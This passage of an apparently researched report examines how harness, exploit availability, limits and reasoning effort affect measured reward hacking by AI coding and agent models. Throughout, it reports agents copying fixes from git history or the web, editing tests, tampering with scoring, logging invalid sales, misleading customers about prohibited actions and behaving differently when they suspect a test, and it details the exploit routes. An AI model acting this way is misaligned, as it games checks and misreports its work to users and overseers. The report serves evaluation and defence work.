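On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had a larger spread than the smaller Claude models once the faulty runs were excluded, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the harness. GPT-5.5 had a spread of only 6 points, but the Claude result means an evaluator can't assume that harness drift will matter less as models improve.

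### Why hacking need not follow success

Task success and hacking can change separately because an ordinary score may count both honest solutions and successful hacks. Suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks honestly and hacks a quarter of the rest, which gives a hack rate of 10% and a score of 70%. In a better harness, it solves 80% honestly and hacks half of the rest. The score rises to 90%, but the hack rate is still 10% because the agent hacks a larger share of the fewer tasks it doesn't solve honestly.

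Such hacks do occur in tests that measure success. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, instead of solving the task. A harness with better web search could raise scores by making such answers easier to find.

In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5's cheating fell by 91 points between prompts that made no significant difference to honest scores. This is the clearest example of hacking changing while success does not. Vats and Golev's results suggest another way this could happen. With both models, Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, while OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a plausible but wrong solution or ran out of turns, yet the two harnesses had the same or similar success rates. Vats and Golev did not measure hacking, but a harness that keeps a stuck agent working also gives it more chances to find an exploit.

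Rule-breaking is closer to reward hacking, but the evidence on it is also mixed. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four open-weight models in a simulated bank, where customers sometimes asked for things the bank's rules prohibited. Averaged over the models, the share of cases handled correctly varied by 4.8 percentage points across five harnesses. It varied by 11.5 points for one model and 1.9 for another, but the test of whether the harness effect differed between models fell slightly short of significance (p = 0.07).

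In one of these harnesses, a second copy of the same model checked each action and message before it went out. The check reduced the violation rate from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the agents refuse legitimate requests more often. Separately, in 26% of violations, the agent told the customer that it had not taken the prohibited action, so a harness that logged only the conversation would have hidden those cases.

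Huyut also cites a study by Gringras in which the harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in measured safety across six models, and a study by Liu and colleagues in which the same model behaved differently in its native harness and in a shared one. None of this work tests hacking for a higher score, but it suggests that a small average effect can hide larger effects on particular models, which matters here because a trend compares particular models.

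### A common harness or each model's own?

Zhang and colleagues argue that models can't be validly compared using scores from different harnesses. They accept comparing models in one locked harness or on the full grid of models and harnesses described earlier. In both cases, they want the evaluator to publish a "Harness Card" describing the time limits, tools, context, retry rules, logs, output checks and permissions.

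Their argument rests on a formula for the variance of a score B across models M and harnesses H:

Var(B) = Var_M[E_H(B)] + Var_H[E_M(B)] + Var(model × harness)

E_H(B) is a model's average score over the harnesses, so the first term measures how much models differ on average. E_M(B) is a harness's average score over the models, so the second term measures how much harnesses differ on average. The last term is the interaction between model and harness. Using the same harness for every model removes the second term from a comparison but not the interaction, so a different model might score higher under another harness. The same formula applies to hack rates.

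Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in the same set of harnesses. Changing the harness moved each model's success rate by 8.5 to 13 points, while the models in any one harness differed by only 2.5 to 5 points. Applying the formula to their scores gives a variance of 0.6 for models, 16.7 for harnesses and 1.8 for the interaction, in squared percentage points. The interaction variance is about three times the model variance, so a ranking from a single harness could mislead.

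However, the grid overstates how much the harness matters to a trend across generations. The researchers chose three models with almost equal scores on a public leaderboard, which keeps the variance between models small, and they limit their claim to comparable models. Successive generations may differ more than these models did, in which case the harness would account for a smaller share of the variance. The researchers also counted six reversals of rank among nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts.

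The main objection to a common harness is that developers train models with particular tools, and a model may work less well with unfamiliar ones. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a shared harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues also cite a harness that its makers had tuned around one model and that gave a lower score with another. They concede that any standard harness contains design choices that suit some models better than others.

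The direction of this bias is hard to predict for hacking. A model that struggles with unfamiliar tools may need exploits more often, or may fail to carry them out. If Zhong and colleagues are right that models are more inclined to cheat in the kind of harness they trained in, a harness shared across models could understate how much a model hacks in the one it trained in. The bias may also change over time, even if an evaluator keeps the same harness for three years, because developers may train each new model on tools that resemble that harness less.

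Native harnesses avoid that handicap, but they bring back the confound. They are suitable for comparing products, as Zhang and colleagues agree, but not for comparing the models alone. Hardy and colleagues analysed nine benchmarks and found that they ranked fixed combinations of model and harness with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, on a scale from 0 to 1, but ranked the underlying models with a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84. They also estimated how closely two harnesses' rankings of the same models would agree, with values from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing scientific papers.

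Running every model in the same harness is a better way to measure a trend in the models themselves, since it at least prevents one model from getting tools, instructions or a way to give up that another lacks. Such comparisons have been rare even for task success. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier work had run four or more of their selected models in the same harness on only two of their nine benchmarks.

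Running the same models in their native harnesses as well would show whether the choice of harness matters. If newer models hack less in both sets of runs, the direction of the trend does not depend on that choice. If the trends disagree, a single trend line would hide an interaction between model and harness that an evaluator should report. BAITBENCH ran two models this way, but it never ran GPT-5.4 in Claude Code or Sonnet 4.6 in Codex, so it cannot separate the effect of leaving a familiar harness from the general effect of each harness.

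## When is the same exploit available to every model?

Running every model in one harness gives them all the same tools, but the available exploits may still differ. The sandbox may change between tests, someone may post an answer on the web, or a file may be stored where only some agents will find it. If the hack rate then falls, it may be because the newer model had fewer chances to hack.

### Five levels of availability

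An evaluator can divide an exploit's availability into five levels. The table shows these levels for the `is_prime` project, where the exploit is to edit the test file.

| Level | Condition | Editing the `is_prime` tests |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The environment contains the flaw | The grading script uses the agent's copy of the tests |
| Reach | The agent's tools and permissions lead to it | The agent can write to the test file |
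| Notice | The model can discover it | The file is in a directory the agent can list |
| Limits | The run allows enough time, steps and tokens | Steps remain after the model finds the file |
| Rules | The instructions do not prohibit it | No rule forbids editing the tests |

Models can hack much less often when they have to find the exploit themselves. Another Wordle experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* put the solution in a file and varied how hard the file was to find. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 hacked in every run when the prompt gave the file's location, but never when they had to find it themselves, even when it was in their starting directory. The other three models hacked less often as the file became harder to find.

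The same limit can be more restrictive in one harness than in another. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, moved OpenAI models from Codex to a generic harness called Terminus-2. Success fell by up to 29.9 points, and a larger budget per task closed the gap. A slower harness could likewise leave a model without enough budget to finish an exploit that takes many steps. Tight limits probably matter less for exploits that agents find quickly. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) planted the solutions and tests in the agent's file system for the same 89 tasks, and half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run.

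Unlike the other levels, a rule tells a model not to do something but does not prevent it. When Roth and colleagues told agents not to read the planted folder, Gemini 3.1 Pro still used its files in 16.3% of runs and GLM-5.2 in 4.5%, while the other three models never did. An evaluator should therefore count a prohibited exploit as available, but give every model the same prohibition.

### Hard cases

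Suppose the harness's editing tool blocks access to a file containing the answers, but the agent can still read the file through a shell, a tool that runs typed commands. The exploit is available even to a model that gives up after the editor's error, because availability depends on everything the agent can do. In a harness with only the editor, the exploit would be unavailable. Restricting the file through the sandbox's file permissions avoids this difference, since they apply to every tool.

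Any agent with an internet connection can reach answers on the web, even if its harness has no search tool. CAISI found agents using ordinary command-line and Python tools to look up published solutions to Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. GPT-5 succeeded this way three times, o3 once and the other models never. The number of runs per model varied, so these counts do not establish a trend. Conversely, an agent in a sandbox with no internet connection can still look up answers if its model has web search that runs on the provider's servers.

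The web also changes without any action by the tester. If someone publishes a solution between two tests, only the newer model can use the exploit. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes repairs to 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, some of them needed because outside software had changed since the benchmark was built. CAISI's *Background* reports that Scale AI found models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked a single website, Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks and their answers.

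An exploit can be useful only to a strong model and still be available to every model, because the environment gives them all the same chance to use it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, agents could read the source code of games with planted bugs, but triggering a bug did not always help them win. If a newer model is the first to use such an exploit, the cause is a change in the model rather than the setup.

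### What a tester can equalise

A tester can give every model the same exploit and the same access to it, because both are properties of the environment. The tester can also set the same limits and rules, although models will still differ in how fast they work and how closely they follow the rules. Whether a model notices the exploit depends partly on the model, so the tester can control only the clues, such as whether the harness lists the files at the start.

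The remaining differences come from the model, and a trend should include them. A model that is better at spotting flaws in a test will probably also spot more of them in real work. If evaluators hid the exploit more carefully from the newer model so that both models found it equally often, they would remove a real difference from the trend.

Evaluators who want to know only whether models have become more willing to hack can tell every model where the exploit is, which removes most of the difference in skill. When told, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 hacked Wordle in 100% of runs, compared with 0% when they had to find the exploit themselves. The higher figure may overstate their willingness, since a model could take the mention of a file as permission to read it. An evaluator can report both measures, but a trend that switched from one to the other would be meaningless.

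Models can hack at very different rates even when the same exploits are available to them. Thaman ran DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the same tasks, with the same tools and no network access. The two models share an architecture and initial training, but V3 hacked in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Since both had the same exploits available, the difference probably comes from their later training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, whereas V3's later training relied mainly on worked examples. The comparison is between whole training procedures, so it does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

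### The fixes in SWE-bench's stored history

In each SWE-bench task, the agent gets a copy of a public software project as it stood before programmers fixed a bug. These projects keep their history in Git, which stores each saved version as a commit. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that returning a project to an older commit leaves the later ones in storage. Deleting the names that point to those later commits does not erase them until Git runs a clean-up, which by default keeps recent data. An agent that searched this history could find the programmers' own fix.

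SWE-bench users discovered agents doing this in 2025. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that IQuest-Coder-V1 scored 81.4% but copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the stored history. Counting only successful hacks, that is a hack rate of about 20% of all tasks. CAISI found a milder case in its own records, in which Claude Opus 4 sometimes viewed later commits but never the fix for the bug it was working on.

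Evaluators can fix this by removing the later history before the agent starts. Superconductor, which runs its own coding benchmark, does this but keeps the earlier history, so agents can still consult it as a programmer would. After the fix, no model can use the exploit. A successor to IQuest-Coder with the same habits would appear to have improved from 20% to zero. Because the drop would come from the change in environment, an evaluator should record the newer model's rate for this exploit as missing.

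Even with the history removed, a model can get the answer in other ways. The AI company Poolside reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that after it cleaned up the local project, the next exploit was to search GitHub for the project and its fix. The web may be the more common source. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 took the fix from the web in 57% of the runs it examined and from the stored history in 9%.

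Evaluators may not know that their setups differ. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recounts that CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI found no clear preferred configuration in the benchmark's documentation, so it learned of the difference from records that other evaluators had posted. It now runs coding tests offline, so later models will not have the web exploit that o3 used. After the history flaw was discovered, SWE-bench users also used public records to check which leaderboard results it had affected.

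### Adjusting the rate for opportunity

If an evaluator knows which tasks have a particular exploit open, the hack rate for that exploit splits into two parts. Let *a* be the share of runs in which the exploit is open and *u* the share of those runs in which the model uses it. The hack rate is then

R = a × u

and the rate adjusted for opportunity is u = R/a. In this invented example, the same model takes the same 100 tasks before and after a repair, with one run per task.

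| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with the exploit open | 40 | 10 |
| Tasks on which the model uses it | 20 | 5 |
| Hack rate | 20% | 5% |
| Rate adjusted for opportunity | 50% | 50% |

The hack rate falls by three-quarters from the first test to the second, but in both tests the model uses the exploit in half the cases where it is available. If a newer model had taken the second test, an evaluator looking only at the hack rate would have credited it with a large improvement.

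A task counts as open if the exploit exists and the model can reach it with its tools and use it within the limits. The evaluator should not exclude tasks where the model didn't notice the exploit, because noticing is part of what *u* measures. If the exploit is closed on every task, *a* and R are both zero and the adjusted rate is undefined, as with the SWE-bench git history exploit after the repair.

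The adjustment makes the rate less precise because it counts only the tasks on which the exploit is open. Twenty hacks in 40 open tasks give a 95% interval of about 35% to 65%, while five hacks in ten open tasks give about 24% to 76%. Running more tasks on which the exploit is closed does not narrow either interval.

The adjusted rate can also mislead if the repair closes the most obvious exploits first. Suppose the model uses the exploit on 16 of 20 tasks where it is easy to spot and on 4 of 20 where it is obscure, which again makes 20 of 40. If the repair closes all the easy cases and half of the obscure ones, the model now hacks 2 of the 10 remaining tasks. Its adjusted rate falls from 50% to 20% although its behaviour has not changed. Comparing only the ten tasks that were exploitable in both tests avoids this error, because the expected rate on them is 20% each time.

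### What hardening closes

Thaman's results illustrate why a repair may affect some models more than others. The full set of protections brought the average hack rate down to 0.8%, and Thaman also tested the protections separately. Securing the scoring files and the checks on submitted work reduced hacking by 41.5%, to about 3.8%, and restricting file access reduced it by 36.9%, to about 4.1%. Each reduced hacking much less than the full set did, because they close different exploits.

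The models also favoured different exploits. DeepSeek-V3 mainly read answers that the environment had leaked, while o3 mainly tampered with the evaluation or skipped required steps. Restricting file access alone would therefore probably reduce V3's hacking by a larger proportion than o3's. Similarly, read-only tests were particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1 in ImpossibleBench.

Thaman set up the unhardened environment to match common practice and planted no flaws in it, so ordinary benchmarks may be similarly exploitable. Wang and colleagues looked for flaws in ten popular benchmarks using BenchJack, an auditing agent that reads a benchmark's code and writes an exploit for it. The exploit must work in a normal test and use only information and actions available to the model being tested. BenchJack found 219 flaws, and its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten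 benchmarks without solving a single task.

Such an audit shows that an exploit exists and how far it reaches, but a tested model may never notice a flaw that BenchJack found by studying the scoring code. BenchJack could hack nearly every task in SWE-bench Verified. In its own records for that benchmark, NIST found that models cheated successfully by looking up newer code in 0.1% of runs and by disabling checks in 0.2%. These figures are lower bounds, and the two groups may have used different versions of the benchmark, but most of the models evidently did not use most of the exploits.

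Given the audit's results, if any flaw counted as an opportunity, *a* would be close to 100% on nine of the ten benchmarks, and adjusting the rate would change almost nothing. The adjustment is useful for a particular exploit that is available on some tasks but not others.

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch the benchmarks. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but a second audit often found new ones, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. The researchers blame designs that are hard to patch, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of patching brought the share below 10%, and on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, it reached zero. A stronger auditor might still find exploits that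 BenchJack missed, so an evaluator who reports a hardened benchmark should list which exploits no longer work.

### Attempts in a sealed sandbox

Models may keep looking for exploits after an evaluator has closed them. Gui tested nine models on 20 tasks from three large software projects, including Linux. All ran in one harness, in a read-only sandbox without network access or the project's later history. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer in some runs. They searched the project's history, then Git's raw storage, and then the rest of the file system for newer code or hidden tests. No model tried this on two of the simplest tasks, correcting an email address and adding a file-type label.

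Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Its only flagged action was to inspect installed packages while working on a build failure, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. In Cursor's runs, the same model had taken more than half of its fixes from the web or the stored history. The tasks and settings differed, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear, and neither result alone is enough to establish how often Opus 4.8 hacks.

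Gui attributes the attempts to training environments that leaked answers. The study did not examine training, so this remains a hypothesis. Using one harness rules out differences in tools as an explanation. But the harness was built on Anthropic's software kit, so only Opus 4.8 worked in its own developer's format, which may have helped it.

An evaluator can continue a trend after closing an exploit by counting attempts, although attempts on open and closed exploits are not fully comparable. An agent that finds the answer can stop looking, but one in a sealed sandbox may try several other places. This affects the number of attempts per run more than the share of runs with at least one attempt.

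The evaluator also has to decide what counts as an attempt. Gui counts both a routine look through the full history and the reproduction of a fix remembered from training as honest work. No sandbox can remove what a model remembers. A newer model may remember more of the fixes and so need to search for them less, which would lower its hack rate without making it less willing to hack.

### Harnesses that supply the answer

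A harness can also give the model the answer before the model has done anything. The Terminal-Bench team calls it cheating when the people who submit an agent alter the benchmark or give the agent information about specific tasks, and reserves "reward hacking" for exploits by the model. It found several harnesses at fault:

- Pilot, from QuantFlow, uploaded each task's tests as part of the agent's setup. The company said this was an accident.
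- OB-1, from OpenBlock, contained encrypted solutions. An earlier submission had also changed the time limits.
- ForgeCode begins by writing a file of instructions for the agent. In several runs it downloaded the solution from the web and put it in that file.

The team removed Pilot and OB-1 from the leaderboard and set the scores of the affected ForgeCode runs to zero. ForgeCode with GPT-5.4 ranked second, with 81.8%, in an April 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard in Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2*.

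If the harness gives the model the tests, the model doesn't have to look for them, so the run should not be counted as either a hack by the model or an honest success. ForgeCode is harder to classify. The team listed it under cheating but applied the penalty it had set for reward hacking. Who was responsible depends on whether the model decided to download the solution or the harness was coded to do so.

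Harbor's *rewardhackbench*, a set of 1,000 Terminal-Bench 2 runs, has separate labels for cheating by the harness (469 runs) and hacking by the model (373 runs). There are enough cases of both kinds to check whether a judge model can tell them apart. The set was assembled to test judges, so these counts do not indicate how common either problem is.

An evaluator can catch some leaks by starting the harness without a model and reading everything it would send to the model. This check would miss a file the model helps write at the start of the run, so the evaluator also needs the full record of the run. Terminal-Bench now requires a record of every successful run and has a judge model examine it.

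### Checking an exploit before each test

An evaluator can confirm that a known exploit is still open by writing a script that attempts it. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, did this for two exploits in machine-learning tasks: changing the code that calculates the score, and reading the test data during training. They ran the scripts under four sets of permissions.

| Permissions | Changing the score | Reading test data |
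|---|---|---|
| No protection | Open | Open |
| Scoring protected | Closed | Open |
| Test data blocked | Open | Closed |
| Both protections | Closed | Closed |

The scripts gave the same result in all 120 runs per setting, with each of two small language models. Agents without a script tried to change the scoring in half of their runs but never tried to read the test data, even where they had access to it. Without the scripts, an evaluator could not have told whether the agents had ignored that exploit or been unable to use it. Atinafu and Cohen used two types of these agents in equal numbers, so one type may have tampered with the scoring in every run and the other in none.

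To measure a trend, the evaluator would run the script before testing each model, with the same harness, permissions and limits that the model will have. A script run directly in the sandbox could miss a restriction in the harness's tools. Checking that closed exploits still fail is equally important. Repeating the checks afterwards would catch changes during the test, such as a newly published answer. The evaluator also needs a control that does nothing wrong, to check that the detector raises no false alarms. Atinafu and Cohen's control produced none.

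A script already knows where the exploit is, so it cannot establish whether a model would notice it. Planting the exploit in the same place in every task at least gives all models a similar chance, and it also makes *a* equal to 100%, so the hack rate needs no adjustment. Roth and colleagues did this in Terminal-Bench with a program that copies each task's solution and tests into a folder the agent can read. File monitors record any access. When the researchers added no instruction about hacking, the rates were:

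| Model | Runs with a hack |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% |

The planted files were the same for every model, but the Claude, GPT and Gemini models ran in their developers' harnesses and the other two ran in Terminus-2. Some agents may therefore have been more likely to come across the folder. The rules were also less clear than the researchers intended. They describe a note in the folder as indicating that agents should not explore it, but the printed text is only a description of the folder's contents.

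File monitors detect access more reliably than a judge model can, but they do not show why an agent opened a file. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The monitors also miss every exploit that the researchers did not plant, so the measured rates are lower bounds on the total rate of reward hacking.

A planted exploit measures only one kind of hacking, and models can rank differently on another. Roth and colleagues ran four of the five models on ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. The models hacked in 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks on ImpossibleBench and in at most 2% of the tasks on EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often in the tasks with planted exploits and least often on ImpossibleBench. Replacing one exploit with another halfway through a trend could reverse the order of the models.

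An exploit may become easier for later models to notice even if it doesn't change. Roth and colleagues have published their environments and run records, so developers can check the results, but later models may also train on them. A model that has done so could recognise the folder as a trap and avoid it, or know to look there from the start. An evaluator could test for this by planting the same kind of exploit in unpublished tasks and comparing exploit rates between the published and unpublished tasks.

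## Do reasoning effort and other inference settings change the rate?

Even when every model can reach the same exploit, a tester must still choose how long each model may think and work. Most providers offer named levels of reasoning effort, from "none" or "low" up to "xhigh" (extra high) or "max". Changing the level does not change the model itself, so in a trend that compares models, any effect of the level on the hack rate comes from the test setup.

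### What an effort level controls

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several of the different ways developers create these effort levels. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to respond to an effort keyword in the system prompt. Qwen3 has a thinking budget, and the software running the model interrupts its reasoning when the budget runs out. The developers of Kimi K3 penalized the model in training for exceeding a token budget that included the text of its tool calls. These methods don't ensure that "high" on one model is equivalent to "high" on another.

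Models also differ in which effort levels they offer. GLM-5.2 has only none, high and max, so "high" is its lowest setting with reasoning on, while GPT-5.6 Sol has low and medium below "high". A label's meaning can also change during a single model's training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares versions of Astra from different points in training at the same requested effort, but warns that the length of the reasoning may have changed.

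A token budget is usually a maximum, so it is less exact than it looks. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, one model may stop after 500 and another may use all 16,000. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same number of tokens can hold different amounts of reasoning.

Effort can also change how many actions an agent takes. On SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues found that it averaged 14.7 model calls per run at low and 28.4 at xhigh. The number of actions does not always rise with effort. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of agents that revive old software, Claude Opus 5 took 65 turns on one task at low effort, 46 at high and 101 at xhigh. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote 26% more tokens on one group of tasks at high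 effort than at its default, but made fewer tool calls per run (54 instead of 89). Agents often come across exploits while exploring, so a change in effort may affect their chances of finding one as well as how they reason.

### Finding an exploit or thinking better of it

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues set out two opposite predictions about how more thinking affects reward hacking. If models hack on impulse and tend to reason in well-behaved ways, more thinking should reduce hacking by giving them time to reconsider. If they hack deliberately, it should increase hacking by giving them time to notice a flaw in the scoring and plan how to use it. On ordinary tasks, more thinking may also help models find an honest solution, so that they don't need an exploit.

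The researchers tested the two predictions in eight settings, most of which have nothing to do with code.

| Setting | What counts as a hack |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a rating link more often from angry customers than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one about a Slack assistant |
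| Sales | Reaching a quota by logging an invalid sale |
| Coding, easy problems | Passing every test, including one with a wrong expected answer |
| Coding, hard problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Picking a wrong answer that the prompt says will score well |
| Multiple choice, reward | Picking a misaligned action that earns a high reward |

In several of these settings, including sales and coding, a model cannot reach the target honestly. More thinking therefore cannot lower the hack rate there by helping the model find an honest solution, which makes these settings a cleaner test of the two predictions than ordinary tasks.

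The researchers compared low and high reasoning effort on six models. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, "low" meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and "high" meant 16,000. For o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, they used the providers' own low and high levels.

On average across the settings, all six models hacked more at high effort. The error bars overlapped for three of them, so the evidence from each of those three alone is weak. The agreement between models is better evidence, because if effort made no difference and the models were independent, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would be 1 in 32. However, the models were tested on the same tasks, so they are not fully independent. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call the effect "weakly positive".

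The effect was largest in the OpenAI models. Extra thinking may affect them more, or their low and high effort levels may just be further apart than 2,480 and 16,000 tokens.

The averages also hide opposite effects. Every model hacked less at high effort in at least one setting. In the sales task, more reasoning reduced hacking by the Claude models and increased it in o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A test with more tasks like the sales one could therefore have shown that higher effort lowers the hack rate of Claude models.

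With reasoning switched off, the two Claude models hacked at least as often as at any other level. Their hack rate fell from no reasoning to low effort, then rose again at high effort. The researchers suggest that these models may treat no reasoning as different in kind from a little reasoning. A tester who has measured a model at two levels can't assume that the trend between them will continue at a third.

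### A larger effect in a newer model

Those six models date from 2025. Sun and colleagues tested newer ones in 2026, varying the reasoning effort while keeping the tasks, prompts and harness fixed for each model. In 44 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the project's stored history could contain the reference fix, a flaw users had also found in the original SWE-bench. They counted how often GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix. They then removed the history, as Cursor had, restricted network access to approved sources of software packages, and counted attempts to find an answer online. They ran each task once at each effort level.

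| GPT-5.6 Sol, 44 tasks | Low effort | Xhigh effort |
|---|---|---|
| History present: read the reference fix | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| History present: solved the task | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| History removed: tried to find an answer online | 9.1% | 68.2% |
| History removed: solved the task | 59.1% | 59.1% |

The sample is only 44 tasks, but the 95% intervals for reading the fix don't overlap. They are about 8% to 29% at low effort and 61% to 85% at xhigh. If a tester had used low effort one year and xhigh the next, the measured rate for this exploit would have risen by 59 percentage points with no change of model.

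The extra effort raised the share of solved tasks by 16 points when the fix was available and not at all when it wasn't. Those 16 points amount to only seven tasks, so part of the gain could be chance. After the correction, the share of tasks solved at the highest effort fell for all eight models in the study, by 11 to 30 points. This would be expected if other models were also using the leaked fixes, although the network restrictions may also have made some honest work harder.

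This effect is much stronger than the one Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found, and the kind of exploit may explain the difference. In most of their settings, the model can see how to get a high score from the prompt or a short file. In contrast, a model has to search for a fix in a project's history, and GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly twice as many calls at xhigh on the tasks it solved at every level. No experiment has yet separated the effect of extra searching from the effect of extra thinking.

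Effort may also affect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. When Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at xhigh effort and 50.6% at max, according to OpenAI's system card. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test could therefore have a lower hack rate at max than at xhigh in tests but not in real work.

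Lower effort can also make hacks harder to detect. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes using a language model to search records of its cybersecurity tests for cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which chooses how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating. A judge that relies on written reasoning may miss such cases. Counting particular commands, such as those that read a known fix, is less vulnerable to this problem.

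### Separating effort from training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also examined reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to think before answering. They compared four pairs of open-weight models in which developers had trained the later model from the earlier one:

- DeepSeek V3 and R1
- Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2
- Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B
- OLMo-3-32B-Think-SFT and OLMo-3-32B-Think

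In every pair, the later model hacked more than the earlier one, with increases ranging from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding settings, perhaps because much of this training uses code.

R1 reasons at length before it answers and V3 does not, so these figures could reflect the extra reasoning during the test as well as the difference in training. The Mistral and Qwen pairs have the same problem.

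The two OLMo models come closer to separating training from effort, because the earlier one already writes out its reasoning, which it learned by imitating examples. This pair had the smallest increase, 32%, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. The later model also went through preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and the earlier one learned from text written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, so it may already have acquired some of their behavior.

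The same problem can affect any trend that starts with non-reasoning models and ends with reasoning models. Suppose a tester runs an old model without reasoning and a new one at high effort, and the hack rate rises from 10% to 20%. Running the new model with reasoning off would help show how much of the rise depends on reasoning at test time. A rate of 18% would mean that most of the rise occurs without it, while a rate of 11% would mean that most of the rise depends on it. However, some new models don't allow reasoning to be switched off, and switching it off for the two Claude models above would have given an unusually high rate.

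### Limits and the number of chances

Time, turn and token limits determine how long an agent can keep looking for a solution or an exploit. Newer models may make better use of higher limits. AISI and the company Irregular found that many earlier models soon stopped improving when given more tokens in cybersecurity tests, but models since November 2025 could benefit from token limits 10 to 50 times larger.

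The token limit affects the slope of a trend as well as its level. According to The Decoder, AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and measured the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. For the best models, the horizon rose from about two hours to 14. It had doubled every 67 to 91 days at the lower limit, and doubled every 40 to 50 days at the higher one. AISI was measuring ability rather than hacking, but exploits that take many steps also need many tokens, so a low limit kept fixed for years could hide growth in that kind of hacking.

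The same limit can give models unequal chances. How much an agent can do within a time limit depends on how fast the provider's computers run, and at higher effort the agent spends more of that time thinking. In their Terminal-Bench runs, Sun and colleagues multiplied the time limits by three for GLM-5.2 and Inkling, five for Kimi K3 and nine for DeepSeek V4 Flash, to allow for the service that hosted them. In their SWE-bench Pro tests, a run that cost more than $5 counted as a failure even if its solution passed. Under such a rule, a price cut alone lets the agent do more work before it reaches the limit.

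Long runs can also exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so some harnesses summarize or delete earlier parts. If the summary leaves out a file of answers that the agent found, the agent has to find it again, but if it leaves out a rule against using the file, the agent may stop following the rule. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, models that remembered earlier games usually repeated a hack once they had discovered it.

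The Claude Code bug of March and April 2026 accidentally removed the agent's earlier reasoning. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, but the software cleared it on every later turn and kept only the latest block. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. The bug could have affected a test run that paused for over an hour but not a shorter run of the same task.

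Some testers give a model several independent attempts at a task and keep the best. If the model hacks in a share p of attempts, the chance that at least one of k attempts contains a hack is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of being a hack, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts is a hack is 41%. If the tester selects the highest-scoring attempt and hacks score highest, the hack rate among selected solutions will be about four times the rate per attempt. The real increase would usually be smaller because attempts at the same task tend to resemble one another. Repeated submissions within one run work differently because the agent learns from each failure. In ImpossibleBench, they raised cheating by 5 percentage points on average.

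### When the provider changes the settings

A tester who doesn't set the effort level gets the provider's default. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default to medium in March 2026 because long thinking could make the program look frozen. It added notices telling users how to change the level, but most stayed on medium. Fortune (2026) reported that Pro subscribers could not change the default in Anthropic's desktop app or in Cowork, another Anthropic product.

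Anthropic later reversed the change, but defaults can still differ between models. In late April, after the release of Opus 4.7, Claude Code defaulted to xhigh for that model and high for all others. Anyone who compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 in Claude Code with those defaults would have given the newer model more effort. Setting the level explicitly avoids this if the harness passes the setting on. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* checked the outgoing requests and confirmed that they differed for each of the five levels.

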